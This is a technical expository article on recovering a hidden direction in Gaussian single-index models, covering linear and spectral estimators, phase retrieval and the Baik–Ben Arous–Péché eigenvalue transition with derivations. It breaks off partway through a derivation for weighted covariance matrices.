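# Weak recovery of a signal from nonlinear labels: the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, spectral methods and gradient-based training

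## What does it mean to recover a hidden direction from nonlinear labels?

A single-index model is a regression problem in which each label depends on a high-dimensional input only through the input's projection on one fixed, unknown direction. The task is to find that direction from examples. Weak recovery requires only that the estimate line up with the hidden direction better than a random guess would, by a margin that does not shrink as the dimension grows. For some kinds of label, any fixed number of samples per dimension is enough, however small. When changing the sign of the projection leaves the label the same, no method works until the number of samples per dimension passes a critical value. The usual approach in this case is to build a large matrix from the data and take its top eigenvector. This begins to work abruptly, at a change in the matrix's spectrum known as the Baik–Ben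 Arous–Péché (BBP) transition.

Statisticians have studied such models for decades, often as generalized linear models. Much of the current interest comes from the theory of neural networks, because a single artificial neuron computes a function of one projection of its input. *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo, 2026) describes models with one or a few hidden projections as a canonical setting for studying how learning algorithms find the features that matter for a task. It treats the case of one projection as the benchmark, since exact formulas exist for nearly everything in that case.

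### The model and the goal

Write $w$ for the signal, a vector of length one in $d$ dimensions. Each input $x_i$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and a channel $p(y\mid z)$ turns its projection $z_i$ into a label:

$$x_i \sim N(0, I_d), \qquad z_i = \langle w, x_i\rangle, \qquad y_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid z_i), \qquad i = 1,\dots,n.$$

Because $w$ has length one, $z_i$ is a standard normal variable. The Gaussian distribution of the inputs is the same in every direction, so the inputs alone carry no information about $w$. All the information about $w$ comes from how the labels vary with the inputs.

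The channel may be deterministic, $y=\sigma(z)$, or random. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) includes additive noise, $y=\sigma(z)+\xi$, and multiplicative noise, $y=\xi\,\sigma(z)$, among its examples. It mostly assumes that the channel is known and only $w$ is unknown. Linear regression is the case $y=z$, one-bit compressed sensing is $y=\mathrm{sign}(z)$, and phase retrieval is $y=z^2$.

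Both $n$ and $d$ grow without bound while the sample ratio $\delta = n/d$ stays fixed. Thresholds in $\delta$ are sharp only in this limit. In a simulation with $d$ in the thousands, the success rate rises steeply near the threshold but does not jump.

The quality of an estimate $\hat w$ is its overlap with the signal,

$$\frac{|\langle \hat w, w\rangle|}{\|\hat w\|\,\|w\|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a perpendicular one. The absolute value is there because some channels give $w$ and $-w$ exactly the same labels, and no estimator can then tell the two apart. In the definition that Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, use, an estimator achieves weak recovery if for some constant $\varepsilon>0$ its overlap is at least $\varepsilon$ with probability tending to one as $d$ grows.

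The constant $\varepsilon$ may be tiny, so this can look like a very low bar. A random guess still falls far short of it. Take a unit vector $u$ uniformly at random on the sphere. Its squared coordinates sum to one and all $d$ of them have the same distribution, so each is $1/d$ on average. By symmetry the same holds for the squared inner product with $w$, and the typical overlap is therefore of order $1/\sqrt d$. The chance of doing much better falls off exponentially:

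$$P\big(|\langle u, w\rangle| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

In 10,000 dimensions, a random guess typically has overlap 0.01. The probability that it reaches even 0.1 is below $10^{-21}$, so repeated guessing is not a feasible way to find the direction.

Exact recovery means that the overlap tends to 1. The two goals differ even for noiseless linear labels, $y=z$. With fewer samples than dimensions, there are too few equations to determine $w$, but a decent approximation to it is easy to get. Once $n\ge d$, solving the linear system gives $w$ exactly.

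Weak recovery matters in practice because it often takes most of the data. Iterative methods for fitting nonconvex models usually need a starting point with some correlation to the answer, which they then improve quickly. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, made this precise for online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each sample once. Outside the simplest problems, the algorithm uses all but a vanishing fraction of its data to reach a constant overlap with the signal, and the rest for the final descent.

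### When an average of the inputs is enough

The simplest estimate of $w$ is a weighted average of the inputs,

$$\hat w_{1} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n T(y_i)\,x_i,$$

where the preprocessing function $T$ sets the weight that each label gives to its input. To see what this average contains, split an input into its part along the signal and the remainder, $x = z\,w + x_\perp$. The label depends on $z$ alone, and $x_\perp$ is independent of $z$ with mean zero. The remainder therefore cancels in expectation:

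$$\mathbb E[T(y)\,x] = \mathbb E[T(y)\,z]\;w .$$

With finitely many samples the cancellation is incomplete. In each of the $d-1$ directions perpendicular to $w$ there remains a random error with variance $\mathbb E[T(y)^2]/n$, and the squares of these errors add up to about $\mathbb E[T(y)^2]/\delta$. Comparing the part along $w$ with the total length gives the limit that Mondelli, Thrampoulidis and Venkataramanan (2020), in *Optimal Combination of Linear and Spectral Estimators for Generalized Linear Models*, prove:

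$$\text{overlap} \;\to\; \frac{|\mathbb E[T(y)z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[T(y)z]^2 + \mathbb E[T(y)^2]/\delta}} .$$

For $y=z$ and $T(y)=y$, both expectations equal 1, and the overlap tends to $\sqrt{\delta/(1+\delta)}$. This limit is about 0.71 with one sample per dimension and about 0.1 with one sample per hundred dimensions. For every fixed $\delta>0$, the overlap does not shrink to zero as $d$ grows, so weak recovery has no threshold in this case.

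The formula also gives the best weights. The overlap grows with the ratio $\mathbb E[T(y)z]^2/\mathbb E[T(y)^2]$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is largest for $T(y)=\mathbb E[z\mid y]$, the conditional mean of the projection given the label. Its maximum is $\kappa=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb E[z\mid y]^2\big]$, and the overlap becomes $\sqrt{\delta\kappa/(1+\delta\kappa)}$. We have $\kappa>0$ exactly when the conditional mean is nonzero with positive probability, and then the average with these weights has positive overlap with the hidden direction at every $\delta>0$.

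The choice of $T$ can determine whether recovery succeeds. For example, if $y=z^3-3z$, the unprocessed labels have no correlation with the projection, since $\mathbb E[z^4]-3\,\mathbb E[z^2]=0$, so $T(y)=y$ fails completely. But $y>2$ exactly when $z>2$, and $y<-2$ exactly when $z<-2$. We can therefore give weight $+1$ to samples with labels above 2, weight $-1$ to those with labels below $-2$, and discard the rest. Only about 4.6% of the samples remain, but their weighted average still has overlap 0.45 with the signal at $\delta=1$. Damian and colleagues show the same effect for a sum of a linear term and a sine wave, tuned so that the raw labels look uninformative.

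### When the sign is missing

Now let $y=z^2$. Given the label, the projection is $\pm\sqrt y$ with equal probability, so its conditional mean is zero and $\mathbb E[T(y)z]=0$ for every $T$. The overlap of the weighted average therefore tends to zero at every $\delta$. At finite $d$ it is of order $1/\sqrt d$, as for a random guess. Fitting a linear model by least squares is no better. For labels $|z|$, the fitted vector shrinks to zero as samples accumulate, because $\mathbb E[|z|\,z]=0$, as *The estimation performance of nonlinear least squares for phase retrieval* (2019) points out.

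The argument covers every even channel, that is, one with $p(y\mid z)=p(y\mid -z)$. An example is multiplicative Gaussian noise, $y=\xi z$, where the label can take either sign. Montanari and Wang (2026) note in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that when no $T$ gives a nonzero $\mathbb E[T(y)z]$, weak recovery is impossible for every estimator, not just for averages, once $\delta$ is small enough, however slow the estimator. Phase retrieval therefore has a true threshold, which is $\delta=1/2$ for real signals and vanishing noise.

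The second moment still contains information about the signal. Suppose we keep only the samples with $y>4$, which are those with $|z|>2$. These are the same inputs we kept in the cubic example, but the labels no longer determine which side each one lies on, so the inputs cancel when averaged. Their mean square is about 5.7 along $w$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The kept inputs therefore form a cloud stretched along the line through $w$ and $-w$, and the task is to find that line.

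The quantity that measures this stretching is $\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]-1$. Common channels combine the two kinds of information differently:

| Label | $\mathbb E[z\mid y]$ | $\mathbb E[z^2\mid y]-1$ | Weighted average of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=z$ | $y$ | $y^2-1$ | works at every $\delta>0$ |
| $y=\mathrm{sign}(z)$ | $y\sqrt{2/\pi}$ | $0$ | works at every $\delta>0$ |
| $y=\max(z,0)$ | $y$ if $y>0$; $-\sqrt{2/\pi}$ if $y=0$ | $y^2-1$ if $y>0$; $0$ if $y=0$ | works at every $\delta>0$ |
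| $y=z^2$ | $0$ | $y-1$ | fails at every $\delta$ |

Sign labels are the opposite case from phase retrieval. Mondelli and colleagues observe that the simple average does well on sign labels, while an estimate from second moments is uncorrelated with the signal at any $\delta$.

Defilippis and colleagues argue that it is natural to sort these problems by symmetry. Labels without a symmetry typically have no threshold, while even labels typically have a critical sample ratio. But Damian and colleagues construct smooth functions for which both columns of conditional moments vanish and a number of samples proportional to $d$ is too few for the broad classes of efficient algorithm they study. Such functions need fine tuning, and small perturbations tend to destroy the effect.

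### Phase retrieval outside the model

The squared label comes from physics. A wave has an amplitude and a phase, but no detector can directly record the phase of light, X-rays or electrons. Detectors record only the intensity, which is the squared modulus of the wave, and a computer has to find the phases. Rodenburg (2025), in *Ptychography*, contrasts this with radio astronomy, where the frequencies are low enough for instruments to follow the wave itself. Ptychography recovers the phases by illuminating overlapping patches of a specimen, so that the measurements far outnumber the unknowns. Miao (2025), in *Computational microscopy with coherent diffractive imaging and ptychography*, reviews two decades of rapid progress with such methods. Mondelli and Montanari (2018), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, list further uses in crystallography, astronomy,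 acoustics and quantum mechanics. The problem also interests theorists because it is closely analogous to training a single-layer neural network, as Dong, Valzania and colleagues (2022) point out in their tutorial *Phase Retrieval*.

Physical signals are complex-valued, and an actual instrument's measurements are far more structured than Gaussian vectors. The real Gaussian model drops both features to get exact answers. Restoring complex numbers is the easier step. Mondelli and Montanari prove that it doubles the threshold for weak recovery in the limit of vanishing noise, and they suggest that this is because a complex vector has twice as many real unknowns for the same number of equations. For perfect recovery, the factor is not exactly two. Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Phase retrieval in high dimensions* that approximate message passing, an efficient iterative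 algorithm, recovers a real signal perfectly from about $\delta=1.12$ and a complex one from about 2.027.

From here on, $\delta$ means $n/d$, the signal has length one, and all quantities are real unless the word "complex" appears. Many papers write $\alpha$ for $\delta$, and some square the overlap. Mondelli and Montanari give the signal length $\sqrt d$ and the input coordinates variance $1/d$, which leaves the projection unchanged.

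### Eigenvalues of pure noise

To use second moments, replace the weighted average of inputs with a weighted average of the matrices $x_ix_i^\top$. The split of $x$ into $zw+x_\perp$ gives its expectation:

$$\mathbb E\big[T(y)\,xx^\top\big] = \mathbb E[T(y)]\,I_d + \mathbb E\big[T(y)(z^2-1)\big]\,ww^\top .$$

An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For $y=z^2$ and $T(y)=y$, the expected matrix is $I_d+2ww^\top$. It multiplies $w$ by 3 and every perpendicular vector by 1, so its top eigenvector is the signal. With $d$ fixed and unlimited data, computing the top eigenvector would therefore recover the signal. With $n=\delta d$ samples, each entry of the estimated matrix is close to its expected value, but the errors in all $d^2$ entries together move the eigenvalues by an amount that does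 not vanish as $d$ grows.

The cleanest place to see this is a matrix with no signal in it at all, the sample covariance matrix

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top .$$

For a unit vector $v$, the number $v^\top S v$ is the average of $\langle v,x_i\rangle^2$, the spread of the sample along $v$. The largest eigenvalue of $S$ is the greatest sample spread in any direction. The true spread is 1 in every direction. With $d=1000$ and $n=4000$, the sample spread along a direction chosen in advance is typically within a few hundredths of 1, while the greatest sample spread is close to 2.25. It is this large only because it is the most extreme value over all directions in a 1000-dimensional space.

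Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the limiting distribution of these eigenvalues in 1967. As $n$ and $d$ grow at ratio $\delta\ge1$, the histogram of the eigenvalues of $S$ approaches the density

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\delta}{2\pi\lambda}\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\Big(1\pm\frac1{\sqrt\delta}\Big)^2,$$

between $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and zero elsewhere. Its mean is 1 and its variance $1/\delta$. A hundred samples per dimension confine the eigenvalues to the interval from 0.81 to 1.21; with one sample per dimension they range from 0 to 4. For $\delta<1$ there are fewer samples than dimensions, a fraction $1-\delta$ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, and the rest follow the same formula.

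This continuous part of the spectrum is the bulk, and $\lambda_+$ is its upper edge. An outlier is an eigenvalue that stays a fixed distance away from the bulk as $d$ grows. One eigenvalue is only a fraction $1/d$ of the histogram, so the limiting density does not show whether there are outliers, and the largest eigenvalue needs a separate analysis. For $S$ it converges to $\lambda_+$, so pure noise of this kind produces no outliers. The top eigenvector of $S$ is also useless as an estimate. Rotating all the inputs does not change their distribution, so this eigenvector is equally likely to point in any direction, and its overlap with any fixed direction is again of order $1/\sqrt d$.

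## What is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition?

Suppose now that the inputs do vary more along one direction than along the others. In the spiked covariance model, which the statistician Iain Johnstone proposed in 2001, each input is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and population covariance

$$\Sigma = I_d + \theta\, ww^\top, \qquad \theta>0 .$$

The inputs have variance $1+\theta$ along the signal $w$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction, where $\theta$ is the strength of the spike. The model has no labels, so the task is to find $w$ from the inputs alone. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, give electrocardiograms as an early example. Successive heartbeats vary around an average beat in a few characteristic ways, and measurement noise adds the same variance in every direction.

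The spike has to compete with the noise eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix $S$, which reach up to $(1+1/\sqrt\delta)^2$. Its effect on the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ and the top eigenvector $\hat v$ sets in at $\theta=1/\sqrt\delta$:

$$\lambda_1 \to \begin{cases}(1+\theta)\Big(1+\dfrac{1}{\delta\theta}\Big) & \theta>1/\sqrt\delta\\[2mm] \Big(1+\dfrac1{\sqrt\delta}\Big)^2 & \theta\le 1/\sqrt\delta\end{cases}
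\qquad
\langle \hat v,w\rangle^2 \to \begin{cases}\dfrac{1-1/(\delta\theta^2)}{1+1/(\delta\theta)} & \theta>1/\sqrt\delta\\[2mm] 0 & \theta\le 1/\sqrt\delta\end{cases}$$

For a spike of strength $\theta$, the BBP transition occurs at a sample ratio of $\delta=1/\theta^2$. That is one sample per dimension if the spike doubles the variance, and a hundred per dimension if it increases it by 10%.

Take $\delta=4$, where the bulk ends at 2.25 and the critical strength is 0.5.

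| Spike $\theta$ | Largest eigenvalue | Gap to the edge | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.267 | 0.017 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.375 | 1.125 | 0.83 |

At $\theta=1$ the true variance along $w$ is 2, but the outlier is at 2.5. The overestimate, $(1+\theta)/(\delta\theta)$, shrinks as the spike gets stronger, but only to $1/\delta$. Johnstone and Paul also point out that the critical population variance, $1+1/\sqrt\delta$, lies inside the bulk. In the example it is 1.5, below the edge at 2.25. A population variance can therefore be smaller than many of the noise eigenvalues and still produce an outlier above all of them.

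### Deriving the outlier

Choose coordinates so that the signal is the first axis. Collect the first coordinates of the $n$ inputs in a vector $\sqrt{1+\theta}\,g$, and the remaining coordinates in a matrix $Z$ with $d-1$ rows and $n$ columns. All entries of $g$ and $Z$ are independent standard normal variables, so $Z$ is pure noise and $g$ is independent of it. In these coordinates

$$S=\frac1n\begin{pmatrix}(1+\theta)\,g^\top g & \sqrt{1+\theta}\;g^\top Z^\top\\ \sqrt{1+\theta}\;Zg & ZZ^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

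Let $(a,u)$ be an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, where $a$ is its component along the signal and $u$ holds the other $d-1$ components. The lower block of the eigenvalue equation is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\theta}}{n}\,Zg\,a+\frac1n ZZ^\top u=\lambda u .$$

We are looking for an eigenvalue above the bulk. There, $\lambda I-ZZ^\top/n$ is invertible, so we can solve for $u$:

$$u = a\,\frac{\sqrt{1+\theta}}{n}\Big(\lambda I-\frac1n ZZ^\top\Big)^{-1}Zg .$$

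The component $a$ cannot be zero, since $u$ would then vanish too. Putting this $u$ into the upper block and dividing by $a$ eliminates all the noise coordinates at once. This elimination is the Schur complement of linear algebra, and it leaves one equation for $\lambda$. With $K=Z^\top Z/n$, an $n\times n$ matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the noise block, the equation simplifies to

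$$1=(1+\theta)\;\frac1n\,g^\top(\lambda I-K)^{-1}g .$$

The matrix $R=(\lambda I-K)^{-1}$ is the resolvent of the noise. Because $g$ is independent of $R$, the off-diagonal terms in $g^\top Rg$ nearly cancel, and $g^\top Rg/n$ approaches the average of the diagonal entries of $R$. This average has a nonrandom limit, $m(\lambda)$.

To find the limit, write $K$ as a sum over the rows $z_j$ of $Z$, so that $K=\frac1n\sum_j z_jz_j^\top$, and take the normalized trace of the identity $\lambda R-KR=I$. A row $z_j$ is not independent of $R$, but it is independent of the resolvent $R_j$ that leaves this row out. The formula for inverting a matrix after adding one such term gives

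$$\frac1n z_j^\top R z_j=\frac{q_j}{1-q_j},\qquad q_j=\frac1n z_j^\top R_jz_j\approx m .$$

There are about $n/\delta$ rows, so the trace identity becomes

$$\lambda m-\frac1\delta\,\frac{m}{1-m}=1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda=\frac1m+\frac{1}{\delta(1-m)} .$$

The equation for the outlier now requires just $m(\lambda)=1/(1+\theta)$. Substituting this value gives $\lambda=(1+\theta)+(1+\theta)/(\delta\theta)$, which is the outlier formula.

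The threshold is the value of $\theta$ above which the equation has a solution outside the bulk. As $\lambda$ decreases from infinity to the bulk edge, $m(\lambda)$ rises from 0 to its maximum, $1/(1+1/\sqrt\delta)$, which it reaches at the edge, where $d\lambda/dm=0$. The required value $1/(1+\theta)$ lies below this maximum only if $\theta>1/\sqrt\delta$. For a weaker spike, the equation has no solution above the bulk, and the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge. With $\delta=4$, the maximum of $m$ is $2/3$. A spike with $\theta=1$ requires $m=1/2$, which occurs at $\lambda=2+\tfrac14\big/\tfrac12=2.5$.

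The overlap follows from the formula for $u$. The squared length of $u$ relative to $a^2$ again involves only the noise resolvent, and its limit is $-(1+\theta)\lambda m'(\lambda)-1$. Therefore

$$\langle\hat v,w\rangle^2=\frac{a^2}{a^2+\|u\|^2}\;\to\;\frac{-1}{(1+\theta)\,\lambda\, m'(\lambda)} .$$

Differentiating the relation between $\lambda$ and $m$ gives $1/m'=-(1+\theta)^2\big(1-1/(\delta\theta^2)\big)$ at the outlier, which implies the stated overlap. In the example, the squared length of the eigenvector's noise part is two thirds that of its signal part, so the squared overlap is $1/(1+2/3)=0.6$.

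The only properties of the signal coordinate that the argument uses are its mean square and its independence from the other coordinates. Krzakala and colleagues use the same elimination for matrices that weight each input by its label.

Subtracting the edge from the outlier gives a perfect square:

$$(1+\theta)\Big(1+\frac1{\delta\theta}\Big)-\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt\delta}\Big)^2=\theta-\frac{2}{\sqrt\delta}+\frac{1}{\delta\theta}=\frac{(\theta-1/\sqrt\delta)^2}{\theta} .$$

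The gap therefore closes quadratically as $\theta$ decreases to its critical value, while the squared overlap falls only linearly. Just above the threshold, the eigenvector is much more informative than one would guess from a plot of the eigenvalues. At $\theta=0.6$, the outlier is less than one percent above the edge, which is hard to see in a histogram, but the overlap is already 0.46.

### The spiked Wigner model and other kinds of noise

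A simpler model adds the signal directly to a noise matrix. In the spiked Wigner model we observe

$$Y=\theta\,ww^\top+H,$$

where $H$ is a symmetric $N\times N$ matrix of Gaussian noise whose off-diagonal entries have variance $1/N$. The eigenvalues of $H$ fill the interval from $-2$ to $2$, with a density shaped like a semicircle. A number $\lambda$ above the bulk is an eigenvalue of $Y$ exactly when $1=\theta\,w^\top(\lambda I-H)^{-1}w$, and in the limit this becomes $G(\lambda)=1/\theta$, where

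$$G(\lambda)=\int\frac{\rho(t)}{\lambda-t}\,dt$$

and $\rho$ is the density of the noise eigenvalues. For the semicircle, $G$ reaches its largest value, 1, at the edge. The threshold is therefore $\theta=1$. Above it, the outlier is at $\theta+1/\theta$ and the squared overlap is $1-1/\theta^2$. The gap to the edge is $(\theta-1)^2/\theta$, which has the same form as before.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, prove that this recipe works for noise eigenvalues with any limiting distribution of bounded support, provided that the largest and smallest converge to its end points and that the eigenvectors of signal and noise have no preferred alignment. The outlier $\lambda$ then solves $G(\lambda)=1/\theta$, and the squared overlap tends to $-1/(\theta^2G'(\lambda))$. They also prove a matching theorem for multiplicative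 perturbations, which include the spiked covariance model.

Their result also shows that the transition depends on how the bulk density vanishes at its edge. Suppose the density vanishes like the distance to the edge raised to a power $p$. If $p>0$, $G is finite at the edge, so there is a positive threshold. If also $p\le1$, the slope of $G$ is infinite there, so the overlap grows continuously from zero. Semicircle noise has $p=1/2$, as does the Marchenko–Pastur law at its upper edge and, when $\delta\ne1$, at its lower edge. If $p>1$, the slope is finite, and *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) shows that the overlap jumps from zero to a positive value. The overlap can also jump when the eigenvalue that carries the signal overtakes one that does not, because the top eigenvector then switches to the one that carries the signal. *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in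 Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices* (2026) describes this for matrices whose entries depend on the positions of random points.

### What Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved

The transition is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who wrote *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2004, published in a journal in 2005). They studied complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions and any fixed number of spikes. Péché had already shown for $n=d$ that spikes with $\theta<1$ do not separate the largest eigenvalue from the others. Together, they showed that the corresponding bound is critical for every $\delta\ge1$, and they found not only the limit of $\lambda_1$ but also the full distribution of its fluctuations below, at and above the transition.

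Baik, Ben Arous and Péché's proof starts from an exact formula for the distribution of the largest eigenvalue, which depends on an integral that is tractable only for complex data. For real data, they conjectured the same threshold and scales but different limiting distributions. The critical value came out of the computation, and they wrote that "we do not have an intuitive reason yet" for it. They offered a heuristic from last-passage percolation, a model of the longest path through a grid of random waiting times.

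*Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) soon proved the eigenvalue limits for real as well as complex data, at any sample ratio, and without assuming Gaussian entries. In its simulations, the eigenvalues were close to these limits at moderate sizes. With 1000 dimensions, 2000 samples and population variances of 3 and 4 along two directions, the formula predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian data gave 3.78 and 4.59, and data built from random signs gave 3.76 and 4.67. With 100 dimensions and 200 Gaussian samples, the two eigenvalues were 3.55 and 4.66.

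Paul (2007), working independently on real Gaussian data, showed in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* that the eigenvectors also undergo a transition and that an outlier eigenvalue has Gaussian fluctuations. Johnstone and Lu also obtained the overlap formula, which *A Guide for Sparse PCA* cites as a warning to data analysts that the top sample eigenvector converges to the true one only if the number of samples per dimension grows without bound.

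### Fluctuations and the critical window

Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the edge on the scale $n^{-2/3}$. A counting argument explains the exponent. The density vanishes like a square root near the edge, so the number of eigenvalues within a small distance $s$ of it is of order $d\,s^{3/2}$. This number is about one when $s$ is of order $d^{-2/3}$, which is the same order as $n^{-2/3}$ because $d$ and $n$ are proportional. After rescaling, the fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom distribution, a skewed distribution that Craig Tracy and Harold Widom found for the largest eigenvalue of Gaussian random matrices. It has different versions for real and complex data. A spike below the threshold does not change this limiting distribution.

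Above the threshold, the outlier has ordinary Gaussian fluctuations on the scale $n^{-1/2}$. For real data the standard deviation, as Johnstone and Paul give it, is

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,(1+\theta)}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1-\frac1{\delta\theta^2}} ,$$

and for complex data the variance is half as large. If several equal spikes share the top position, Baik and colleagues find that the Gaussian gives way to the largest eigenvalue of a small random matrix with one row for each of these spikes.

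For 1000 dimensions and 4000 samples, fluctuations at the bulk edge have a Tracy–Widom scale of about 0.009. At $\theta=1$ the outlier lies 0.25 above the edge and has a standard deviation of 0.039, so it is clearly separated from the bulk. At $\theta=0.6$ the gap is 0.017, only about twice the scale of the edge fluctuations, and a single data set may not show a convincing outlier.

The two regimes meet in a critical window of width $n^{-1/3}$ around $\theta=1/\sqrt\delta$. The window has this width because the gap is quadratic in the distance from the threshold, so a spike at distance $n^{-1/3}$ has a predicted gap of order $n^{-2/3}$, the same order as the fluctuations at the edge. Inside the window, Baik and colleagues found a family of distributions that interpolates between the two regimes. Alex Bloemendal and Bálint Virág later did the same for real data.

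In the example with 4000 samples, this window's natural unit is 0.066, or 13 percent of the critical strength. Multiplying both the number of samples and the dimension by a thousand makes the window only ten times narrower.

The eigenvector inside the window was much harder to analyze. For the spiked Wigner model, *Eigenvector distribution of random matrices under critical finite-rank deformations* (Bao, Wang and Zhu, 2026) shows that the eigenvector's squared overlap with the signal is of order $N^{-1/3}$ and remains random after rescaling. The limiting law for real matrices was previously unknown. The overlap still tends to zero, so this is not weak recovery. But when $N=1000$, $N^{-1/3}$ is 0.1, while a random direction has a squared overlap of about 0.001. A simulation of this size could easily seem to show recovery at the critical point.

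All these results assume a fixed number of spikes. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, let the number of equally strong spikes grow in proportion to the dimension. The spikes then produce a second continuous band of eigenvalues, which separates from the noise at a critical strength above $1/\sqrt\delta$. The increase is proportional to the cube root of the number of spikes per dimension. At $\delta=4$, one spike per thousand dimensions raises the critical strength from 0.5 to about 0.6. For a single spike, their formula gives a shift of exactly 3/2 times the natural unit of the critical window.

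### When the top eigenvector fails

Physicists had found the same threshold a decade earlier, under the name of retarded learning. A learner gains nothing about the hidden direction until it has seen a critical number of examples. *Phase transition in PCA with missing data* (2019) traces the first calculation of this kind to Michael Biehl and Andreas Mietzner in 1993. They used the replica method, a nonrigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials. Forner and colleagues note that Hoyle and Rattray later derived the outlier formula with the same method.

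Herschkowitz and Opper (2001), in *Retarded Learning*, gave a rigorous version that applies to every estimator. They compared how well the best possible estimator and one that assumes no special direction describe the distribution of the data. For Gaussian data with variance $1+\theta$ along a uniformly random direction, the two perform equally well to leading order in the dimension when $\delta\le1/\theta^2$. The top eigenvector begins to correlate with that direction at the same threshold, $\delta=1/\theta^2$, so for this model its failure below that value reflects a lack of information in the data.

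That conclusion depends on the model. If $\theta$ is negative, for instance, the signal is the direction of least variance, so the top eigenvector is useless at every sample ratio. The bottom eigenvector can be used instead. Baik and Silverstein show that for $\delta>1$ an eigenvalue separates below the bulk once $\theta<-1/\sqrt\delta$.

Prior knowledge about the signal can matter even more. Suppose we know that $w$ is one of the coordinate axes, and take $\theta=0.3$ with 1000 dimensions and 4000 samples. The spike is well below the critical strength of 0.5, so in the large-size limit the top eigenvector has no overlap with $w$. But we can compare the sample variances of the 1000 coordinates, each of which has a standard error of about 0.02. The coordinate along the signal has a variance of about 1.3, while the largest of the 999 noise variances is around 1.07, so picking the coordinate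 with the largest variance finds $w$ exactly.

The distribution along the hidden axis may also have structure beyond a changed variance. Herschkowitz and Opper stated their bound for a general zero-mean distribution along this axis, but Buhot, Gordon and Nadal replied in a comment that such structure can allow learning from far fewer examples. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix cannot use it, because the matrix contains only second moments. In a single-index model, the labels provide further information, and weighting the inputs with them can change the matrix and therefore the threshold.

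## How do nonlinear labels give rise to such a transition?

For nonlinear labels, the counterpart of the sample covariance matrix is the weighted covariance matrix

$$D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n T(y_i)\,x_ix_i^\top .$$

Its expectation has a spike of height $\mathbb E[T(y)(z^2-1)]$ along the signal. In phase retrieval, this height is positive for any increasing function $T$.

This resembles the spiked covariance model, but the BBP formulas do not apply directly. In that model, all samples have equal weight and the inputs themselves have extra variance along the signal. Here, the inputs are isotropic and the weights are unequal. Random matrix theory had long covered covariance matrices with unequal weights, but only when the weights were independent of the inputs. The weight $T(y_i)$, however, depends on $x_i$ through the projection $z_i$, and this dependence is the only trace of the signal in $D$.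 Shuffling the labels among the samples would preserve the distribution of the weights but remove the spike.

The problem remains solvable because each weight depends on just one coordinate of its input and is independent of the other $d-1$.

### Deriving the bulk and the outlier

In *Phase Transitions of Spectral Initialization for High-Dimensional Nonconvex Estimation*, Lu and Li (2017) found the exact limits of the two largest eigenvalues of $D$ and of the top eigenvector's overlap with the signal. We can derive these limits by eliminating the noise coordinates again, as Krzakala and colleagues do.

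Take the signal as the first axis, split each input into $x_i=(z_i,u_i)$, and write $T_i$ for $T(y_i)$. Then

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}a & q^\top\\ q & P\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\frac1n\sum_i T_iz_i^2,\quad q=\frac1n\sum_i T_iz_i\,u_i,\quad P=\frac1n\sum_i T_i\,u_iu_i^\top .$$

The block $P$ is pure noise, since its weights are independent of the vectors $u_i$, and it determines the bulk of $D$. Eliminating the perpendicular components of an eigenvector shows that a number $\ell$ above the spectrum of $P$ is an eigenvalue of $D$ exactly when

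$$\ell=a+q^\top Rq,\qquad R=(\ell I-P)^{-1}.$$

Everything now depends on one number, the limit $g$ of $\frac1n\operatorname{tr}R$. The same leave-one-out argument as in the spiked covariance model gives

$$\frac1n\,u_i^\top Ru_i\approx\frac{g}{1-T_ig}.$$

We use this approximation twice. First, dividing the trace of the identity $\ell R-PR=I$ by $n$ gives an equation for the noise alone:

$$\ell g-\mathbb E\Big[\frac{Tg}{1-Tg}\Big]=\frac1\delta .$$

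Second, we expand $q^\top Rq$ as a double sum over samples. A term with $i\ne j$ contains $u_i^\top Ru_j$. Reversing the sign of $u_i$ alone changes the sign of this term but leaves $P$ unchanged, so the term averages to zero. The terms with $i=j$ remain, and together with $a$ they give

$$a+q^\top Rq\;\to\;\mathbb E[Tz^2]+\mathbb E\Big[\frac{T^2z^2g}{1-Tg}\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{Tz^2}{1-Tg}\Big].$$

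Now put $\lambda=1/g$ and define

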